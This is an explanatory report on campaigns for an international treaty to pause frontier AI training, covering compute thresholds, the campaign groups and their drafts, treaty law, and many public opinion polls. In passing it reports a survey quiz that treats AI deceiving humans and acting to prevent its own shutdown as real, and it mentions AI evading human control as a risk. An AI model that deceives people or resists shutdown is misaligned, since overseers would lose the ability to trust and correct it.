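# Support for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, and what such a treaty would require

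## What a treaty to pause AI means and where the idea came from

A treaty to pause AI would be a binding agreement between states to stop the training of more capable general AI systems until certain conditions are met. No such treaty exists, but there are drafts, and campaign groups on several continents want governments to negotiate one. Most of these campaigners fear that a company will build an AI system nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. The idea goes back to an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories mainly addressed companies and did not mention a treaty.

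### How companies train a frontier model, and why so few can

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, today the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers (the parameters) that together turn an input text into an output text. Developers start with random parameters, have the network guess the next word-piece, or token, in a stretch of text, and adjust every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the guess better. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, turns the text predictor into a system that can hold a conversation or write software. Much of the worry about control arises because nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably determine it by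 examining the parameters.

Every adjustment requires arithmetic. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total used to train a model is its training compute, which a common rule of thumb estimates as six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Treaty drafters like this measure because they can write it into a rule as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which authorities monitor, license or prohibit a run.

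So few companies take part because the hardware is expensive. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, and because chips differ, policy papers convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in real training. At that rate, one chip would take almost 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand would take about a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, in the summary of its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that price, ten thousand would cost about $300 million, not including the building, electricity or engineers.

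Most of the companies that can spend on this scale are American, and the campaign group PauseAI (2024) describes the United States as home to virtually all leading AI companies. The other major group of developers is in China and includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which work under American export restrictions on the best chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that builds the most advanced machines TSMC needs. MIRI says these bottlenecks make it easier to control or track new chip production, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

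However, the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers find more efficient methods, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Hardware also gets cheaper. PauseAI expects that developers will one day be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. If so, any FLOP threshold will become outdated.

### Pause, ban, slowdown, standards

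People who want "AI to stop" may want any of four things.

A pause is a halt to training more capable general AI systems that is meant to end when stated conditions are met. An exit condition is what somebody must show or agree to before the halt ends. For example, PauseAI proposes that nobody train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed.

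A ban has no planned end and usually targets superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Under a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced pace. OpenAI once suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted that passage back to the company. In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic again urged the United States to coordinate with China on a slower pace, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*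 (2026).

Mandatory safety standards regulate how AI companies behave without limiting the pace of development. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require independent audits of AI companies, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

| Demand | Example | Still allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis; smaller general models, above a certain size only with an agency's approval | Training general systems beyond GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety |
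| Ban | The permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill | Ordinary chatbots and other systems below the line | Developing or deploying superintelligence, at any date |
| Slowdown | An agreed limit on the growth of training compute | Larger models every year, within the agreed rate | Growth above that rate |
| Standards | The FRONTIER Act | Training at any scale, by companies that submit to audits | Escaping the audits; the government could also step in against a model that poses catastrophic risk |

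The categories overlap, mostly because of the conditions for ending a pause. PauseAI concedes that aligning AI with human aims may prove impossible, in which case it would never allow the training and its pause would become a ban. A safety standard that no developer can meet has the same effect as a pause. One bill can also combine several demands. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". The pause in his bill would last until a new federal agency had written its rules.

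One risk of a pause is what both critics and supporters call overhang. Chips would accumulate and methods would improve while large training runs were banned, so AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended.

"Superintelligence" also means different things to different groups. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, uses it for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The campaign group ControlAI uses it for AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, a definition based more on power than on test scores. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarizes the Sanders–Casar bill as covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Because of the word "match", a ban with that wording would include human-level AI,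 a technology that many people who oppose superintelligence would welcome.

### From an open letter to a draft agreement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help policymakers create new regulators and a way to track large pools of computing power. The letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline,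 gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for stopping a technology.

The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's printed version, and later reached 31,810. No major laboratory paused. A year later, in *The Pause Letter* (2024), Aguirre, the institute's executive director, still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race". It is hard to see how the request could have worked, because each laboratory would have had to stop on the assumption that its rivals were stopping too, with nobody to check and no penalty for continuing.

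PauseAI started two months after the letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It is now a volunteer movement with national chapters from Germany to Nigeria. Its public demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty", as da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it came along, but they say a movement needs one clear demand to unite around. They also say that PauseAI US is a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach.

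ControlAI followed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "Responsible Scaling Policies", AI companies' voluntary rules for building more powerful models. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says these policies leave companies free to scale "without limits or guardrails". ControlAI now mostly briefs legislators, and it calls for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because, it says, they do not address the risk of extinction.

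In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, in a copy dated 2026, is Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement targets a system that does not exist yet rather than the next model, and it replaces the letter's six-month limit with two conditions for lifting the prohibition. It does not specify who would judge whether those conditions are met, so it is a statement of principle that would need much more drafting before it could be law.

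Whether it is a "ban" is also debatable. Russell, who signed again, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The press still called it a ban, as in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher). The names in that headline indicate the signatories' political range. The institute's website has since shown 134,015 signatures.

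A month later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted the kind of international agreement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, call for. The two had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. MIRI's draft would cap the compute of training runs, restrict some research, and gather AI chips into declared data centres. It is broader than the demands of campaigners who name only superintelligence, because the team does not know where the point of no return lies. The team would therefore halt all work that pushes general capabilities forward, possibly for decades. MIRI published a further draft in May 2026, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

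Stop the AI Race, a protest movement founded by Michael Trazzi, changed its demand within a year. For its march in San Francisco in March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked chief executives to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory did the same. This condition was meant to fix the defect of the 2023 letter, since a company that makes such a promise gives up nothing until its rivals join. By its fourth demonstration, La Nación reported, the movement was demanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping negotiate a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. People easily confuse the movement with Stop AI, a separate group that protests at the laboratories' headquarters. One of Stop AI's leaders told Fortune, for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that the group had joined one of Stop the AI Race's marches.

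The organisations agree about the danger but ask for different things. PauseAI and MIRI would stop the training of more capable general AI systems now, and MIRI would also restrict research. ControlAI and, more recently, Stop the AI Race focus their demands on superintelligence specifically.

### What makes a treaty binding

A company can drop its own pledge whenever it wants. Anthropic had committed to pause if its AI became too dangerous, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, and no outsider could hold the company to it. Stop The AI Race complained about this when it called its first march.

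Within a country's borders, a national law is much stronger than a treaty because courts can send violators to prison, for up to 20 years under the Sanders–Casar bill. But an American law does not govern a laboratory in Hangzhou, and Congress can repeal it. MeriTalk reported that the bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence elsewhere, so its sponsors evidently see the difficulty. PauseAI encourages countries to pause on their own but does not expect them to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue.

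Governments can also issue a political declaration together. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed one on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration has diplomatic weight but is not legally binding.

A treaty creates a legal duty for the states that join it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. After negotiators settle the text and governments sign it, each state must usually ratify it under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The parties must then perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Because a pause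 treaty would bind states, each government would have to use existing national law or pass new law to stop its own companies. Each party would be obliged to the others to maintain these national bans and licences.

A binding treaty applies only to the states that join it, and no world police force enforces it. When one party commits a serious breach, the others can suspend their own obligations, impose sanctions or go to any tribunal the treaty provides for. Many treaties also allow withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving.

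A legal duty also does little for a government that cannot tell whether its rival is obeying. The serious proposals therefore all include verification, the methods by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement. PauseAI wants an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The new agency's inspectors would look for covert runs, which are prohibited training runs that a state or company hides from them.

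## How many people support a pause, and how the question changes the answer

About two-thirds of Americans say yes when pollsters ask whether they support a pause on advanced AI. When pollsters also offer a slowdown or mandatory safety standards, only a fifth to a third choose the pause, so campaigners and their opponents can both cite accurate figures. Neither figure measures support for a treaty. The evidence on a treaty comes from related questions, such as whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI and whether they would ban another technology by international agreement.

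### The main polls

The newest yes-or-no figure comes from a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders–Casar bill. The progressive polling firm surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and published the result on 9 September 2026, six days after the sponsors announced the bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, while 25% opposed this. Support ranged from 63% among Republicans to 72% among Democrats. Common Dreams paraphrases the question and gives no field dates. Because the bill combines two demands, the 68% doesn't show how many people would have supported the pause alone.

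Two polls from 2025 asked about a pause alone. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults that the survey company ran at its own expense between 30 July and 4 August. Verasight told respondents that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed it. In all, 67% were in favour (36% strongly and 31% somewhat), 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

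Two months later the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until safety is proven. A separate result, easily mistaken for this one, is that 64% think developers should never build "superhuman" AI, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. Thirty percent chose never, which is support for a ban in the strict sense.

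Quinnipiac University asked people to choose among four options for the pace of AI development instead of answering yes or no. It polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, according to Choi, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that 30% wanted the development of powerful AI systems to stop temporarily until their safety could be assessed, 47% wanted it to slow down for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% preferred a faster one. A CBS News poll published on 18 September had a similar result, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised in its headline as Americans wanting to "slow development but not stop it".

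*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The centre asked people to judge the pace of AI development without proposing a remedy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans answered "too fast", a much wider gap than on the Sanders–Casar bill.

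The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favours a cautious approach to AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 using forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results. In one question, the choice was between a law barring systems more powerful than today's and a requirement that companies build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Voters preferred the safeguards by 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between the ban and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. In an older forced choice, from the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress slowed, and 23% favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump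 the Brakes on AI* (2025).

| Question type | Pollster and date | Choice on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Yes or no | Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations exist | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Yes or no | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
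| Graded scale | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four speeds of development | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| Graded scale | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Verdict on the present speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Forced choice | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Forced choice | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
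| Forced choice | Axios Harris, 2025 | Slower and right, or rapid | 77% slower, 23% rapid |

### How the same public can answer 68% and 30%

The two polls most likely differ because they offered respondents different answers. Quinnipiac began interviewing about two weeks after Data for Progress published its result, and support for a pause surely did not halve in that time. Choi attributes growing public anxiety to a run of AI security incidents, and those would, if anything, have increased support.

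When people answer a yes-or-no question about a pause, they compare it with what they think will happen otherwise, which for most of them is AI companies carrying on as they do now. Someone who would most like a slowdown can't choose one, so she says yes if she prefers a pause to the present pace. Quinnipiac's poll includes "slow down" as an answer, so she chooses that instead.

Quinnipiac's shares add up to 96%, so 4% expressed no preference. The table below shows one way the five groups, including that 4%, could have produced the Data for Progress result if both pollsters had reached the same public.

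| First choice in the Quinnipiac poll | Share | Would support the bill | Would oppose it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 47 | 38 | 6 | 3 |
| Current pace | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Faster | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No preference | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 25 | 7 |

About four in five people in the slowdown group would have to support the bill, which seems plausible. The split within that row is made up to fit, and a few people who like the current pace probably supported the bill too. But even if everyone outside the slowdown group had supported it, including those who want AI to go faster, support would reach only 53%, and the other 15 points would have to come from people who prefer a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because Data for Progress polled likely voters while Quinnipiac polled adults, and the bill included a ban on superintelligence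 that Quinnipiac did not mention.

AIPI tested the mechanism more directly, because the same voters answered all of its questions over the same two days. Its "ban" would have barred more powerful systems only until research proved them safe, so in the terms used here it was a pause. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards, a difference of 42 points. AIPI interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The shift was smaller for local data centres, where AIPI kept the wording of the ban identical. There, 57% would ban them if the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% if the alternative came with safeguards.

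"Slow down" does well because it is the middle position when Quinnipiac's respondents are ordered from those who want AI to go faster to those who want it to stop. In a vote between two options, if everyone picked the one nearest their own view, a slowdown would beat a pause by 66% to 30% and the current pace by 77% to 19%. A pause could also beat the current pace, but only with votes from people who would prefer something milder than a pause.

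Support also seems to depend on what would be prohibited. In the AIPI poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, but only 21% chose to halt systems more powerful than today's when they could have standards instead. At least 61% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the first proposal without choosing the second. Part of that gap comes from the format, since the first question offered no alternative. The rest presumably reflects the difference in what would be prohibited. Most people have never encountered an AI smarter than humans and lose nothing today if nobody builds one, whereas they might use next year's chatbot. If so, the public is closer to ControlAI's position than to that of PauseAI and MIRI.

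For a legislator voting only on a pause, the two-thirds figure is the better guide. In a legislature that is also considering a standards bill, as Congress is with the FRONTIER Act, the 21% and 30% figures are closer to what constituents would ask for.

### From a pause to a treaty

The Sanders–Casar bill also calls for international agreements, but according to Common Dreams, Data for Progress asked only about the pause and the ban. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for an agreement with China.

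Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 about trust in international oversight. They presented the results in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A large majority supported oversight in general. When asked how important it is that a responsible body monitor the most capable systems, 78% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

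The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked an institution chose one of the two kinds of partnership.

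The researchers read this as a sign that Americans regard cooperative and international bodies as legitimate overseers, and they treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. The second reading is doubtful, because the answer could also express distrust of everyone on the list, and it was the only option for respondents who think nobody should operate such systems, as many supporters of a pause do. Supporting a body that operates AI is also different from supporting one that forbids it. A person could welcome a multinational partnership that runs a shared laboratory, on the model of the European physics centre CERN, but reject an inspectorate that shuts down training runs.

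The paper's regression is more informative about the obstacles. It estimates how each attitude changes the odds of picking an institution over "none of the above", with the other attitudes, age, income and sex held constant. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% (the coefficient is 0.208, and e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% but had no detectable effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. The difference between the two coefficients for concern about China implies that the odds of preferring the multinational partnership to the US government are only about 40% as high for someone whose concern is 10 as for someone whose concern is 5. The paper does not test that contrast, so the figure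 is rough, but 72% of the sample rated their concern at 6 or more.

Other polls also found some trust in international bodies. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators were among the top choices, ahead of the technology companies. In the AIPI poll, 55% supported international coordination and 26% opposed it. But AIPI described this as coordinating with allies on standards, and China is not an ally. Among Republicans, 49% supported coordination, while 72% wanted export controls to keep AI from adversaries. Under a treaty with China, these voters would have to accept as a partner the country they want to keep from getting the technology.

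Polling on autonomous weapons shows how people respond to a treaty that does prohibit something. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read a briefing and arguments for and against, all reviewed by experts from both sides, before they decided. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in March 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). Between 74% and 81% found the supporting arguments convincing, compared with 60% to 64% for the opposing ones. One opposing argument was that if the United States restrained itself and its allies, enemies who used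 such weapons could gain the upper hand.

Treaty campaigners can take some encouragement from this, because a large majority still wanted the treaty, including its enforcement agency, after hearing that other countries might exploit it. Most of the yes-or-no polls on a pause don't present respondents with any such objection. But the seven-point decline shows that this support can weaken. The two technologies also differ in what people would give up, since many people want what AI might bring but hardly anyone wants to own a weapon that picks its own targets. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts.

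Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found similar goodwill. Of the 2,519 adults they surveyed in October 2025, 61% supported research involving AI and only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Their definition of AI included self-driving cars and photo applications, which most pause proposals would not restrict, so someone can support both AI research in that sense and a pause on frontier training. Support for a pause might still depend on whether a poll presented it as delaying new medicines or delaying superintelligence.

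### China, and publics outside the United States

Many Americans want to slow AI development and also keep up with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to continue competing with China in AI, El Balad reported, and 77% wanted to slow or pause development. Those shares add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents must have given both answers.

If the United States stopped alone, these people would have to give up one of their two wishes. If both countries stopped, they could in principle have both, which is the treaty campaigners' main selling point. Support for a mutual pause might therefore be higher than support for the unspecified pause in most polls, but it might be lower if the question reminded people that China could refuse to sign or could cheat. None of the polls above asked about a treaty to pause AI while mentioning both its costs and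 the possibility that China would refuse, so they don't show which effect is larger.

An AIPI poll from June 2024 asked voters to choose between restraint and a race. TIME reported that half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. This is some evidence that support for restraint survives a mention of China. But in that option the United States enforces the rules, which is easier for Americans to accept than foreign inspectors in their own country.

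The importance people give to competing with China again depends on the answer options. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents said it was an "extremely" or "very" important government priority in AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac's 69% probably includes people who considered competing with China only somewhat important. Even so, a politician who had to choose between the two aims would win more votes by backing human control.

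A treaty would also need governments elsewhere, but the figures from other countries are about regulation in general. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study from that year in which 71% of people across 17 major countries considered AI regulation necessary, and another survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI. Confidence that governments could regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, but only 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. The Chinese figure may be too high, because respondents may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. The low American figure is a problem for treaty supporters, because a treaty would work through the national regulators that about half the public doubts.

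### How much weight the numbers can carry

Advocacy groups commissioned several of these polls, but there is little sign that this skewed the answers to the yes-or-no question. Just under two-thirds supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll, compared with 67% two months earlier in a poll by Verasight, a survey company with no evident stake in the issue.

AIPI presented its poll as evidence that voters prefer safety standards to a ban, but its standards option included safeguards against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control. A respondent who believes those safeguards will work has no reason left to want a pause, but many campaigners think nobody knows how to build them. If the question had described the standards as unproven, more than 21% of respondents might well have chosen the ban.

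Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer proposes, is a greater worry. Verasight mentioned experts who had proposed a pause and none who opposed it. In 2023, YouGov likewise told respondents about the thousand technology leaders who had signed the open letter, but didn't mention any opponents. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the people who knew least about what AI can do ranked an immediate pause second among the approaches they supported. They were also among the most willing to support unrestricted development, at 39%, so some of them must have been agreeing with most of what they read.

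Support also shrinks when a question introduces an opponent. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults in June 2026 would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and the AI companies disagreed about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Gallup found that 97% agreed AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to write them. A pause treaty would lead to this sort of dispute, with companies insisting that their next model is safe.

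Many respondents have thought little about the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, about a quarter had heard little or nothing about AI and a fifth had not used it in the past month. The centre interviewed most of them twice, about four months apart. Their two answers on how AI will affect the United States correlated at 0.64, so the earlier answer accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the later one. People do seem to have lasting attitudes to AI, but they hold them loosely enough that a campaign or a frightening news story could shift them.

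It is unclear whether better-informed people would be more likely to support a pause. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on current AI capabilities. Among those with high scores, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the quiz counted it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe that are likely to worry about AI, so the scoring explains part of the gap. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less worried, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

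Most supporters of a slowdown do not necessarily share the campaigners' main fear, human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs. Being concerned about a risk takes much less conviction than calling it high. A treaty limited to training runs would do nothing about job losses from the models that companies already sell, so some of the people who now answer "pause" might find that it was not what they wanted.

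Public opinion on the pace of AI development seems to have changed little since 2023. That year, 49% of respondents to AIMS, an American survey of attitudes to AI, said development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 64% did. But 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave one, the share rose only from about 60% to 65%, and other differences between the surveys could account for that. Annenberg's figure for people who think the government has done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68% between early spring and summer 2026, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to data centres in people's own area rose more over the same months, from 49% to 61%.

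Finally, respondents can support a pause without giving anything up, and they may care more about other things when they vote. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That is their preference if all else is equal, but in a real election candidates also differ on prices, health care and immigration. AIPI found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean it will decide their own vote. About four in ten of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on AI. Voters who want a pause but think both parties would handle it badly give neither party much reason to offer one.

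## What students think

The most direct evidence on whether students want a pause comes from China. In April 2024, 35% of 1,028 students at the country's two leading universities supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. Most British students surveyed in 2026 wanted close regulation of AI companies, and some American students booed graduation speakers who praised AI. But students who want regulation or dislike hearing AI praised don't necessarily want governments to halt the training of frontier models.

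### Tsinghua and Peking universities, April 2024

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They recruited through "Treehole", a pair of online platforms, each open only to current students of one university, and paid each respondent a randomly chosen sum of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). Students gave their ID on the messaging app WeChat to collect the money, which prevented anyone from answering twice. About 60% of respondents were men. That matched the researchers' own estimate for the two universities, so they did not weight the results.

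The question about a pause repeated the main demand of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Twenty-one percent of the students were neutral or uncertain about a pause. The opposition to a pause fits the students' general optimism about AI. Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and only 7.5% disagreed. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, but only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of people) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Among the risks of AI, students most often ranked surveillance or loss of privacy first. Governments can already use existing models for surveillance.

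The same students were much more supportive of regulation and of working with the United States than of a pause. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. Only 35% supported the pause, so at least a quarter of the sample must have thought cooperation was necessary but not supported a pause. Agreement bias can't have inflated the 61%, because those students had to reject the statement. However, both results match Chinese government policy, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that students who had provided a WeChat ID may have given politically safe answers. The same caution could have lowered support for the pause, because the Communist Party leadership treats AI as central to its economic strategy.

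Corvino and Li contrast their 35% with two American polls from 2023, in which 51% to 61% of adults supported a pause. This gap probably overstates the difference between the two countries. The American questions mentioned the open letter's signatories, but the Chinese one named no supporters. The American polls also sampled all adults, whereas Corvino and Li surveyed students, who may be more optimistic than other people in their country, as students are in Britain. However, a poll of Chinese respondents by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing found even less support. In that poll, 27% backed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% backed a pause on all research into large models, while 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework. Americans also like binding standards much more than a halt.

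The Treehole sample consists of volunteers from two elite universities, so it can't represent Chinese students in general or the Chinese public. It is still useful because many of these students will go on to influential positions, perhaps including ones in which they would negotiate a treaty. The students also answered before the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 and before the AI security incidents of 2026. The first may have made them prouder of Chinese AI and the second more worried about it, so it is hard to guess which way their opinions have moved.

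### British students in 2026

The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Britain between 16 and 29 April 2026, and weighted the sample by gender, age and level of course. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) compares their answers with those of the public, young people and employers. In one question close to the subject of a pause, respondents had to choose whether AI companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm, or whether governments should regulate them closely, even if that slows development.

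| Group | Regulate closely | Develop freely | Don't know | "Regulate" among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |
| Ages 16 to 29 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| University students | 63% | 27% | 10% | 70% |
| Employers | 66% | 29% | 5% | 69% |

Students were twice as likely as the public to want companies to develop AI freely. The two groups look almost identical in the first column because so many of the public were unsure. In the last column, which is calculated from the others, students match employers.

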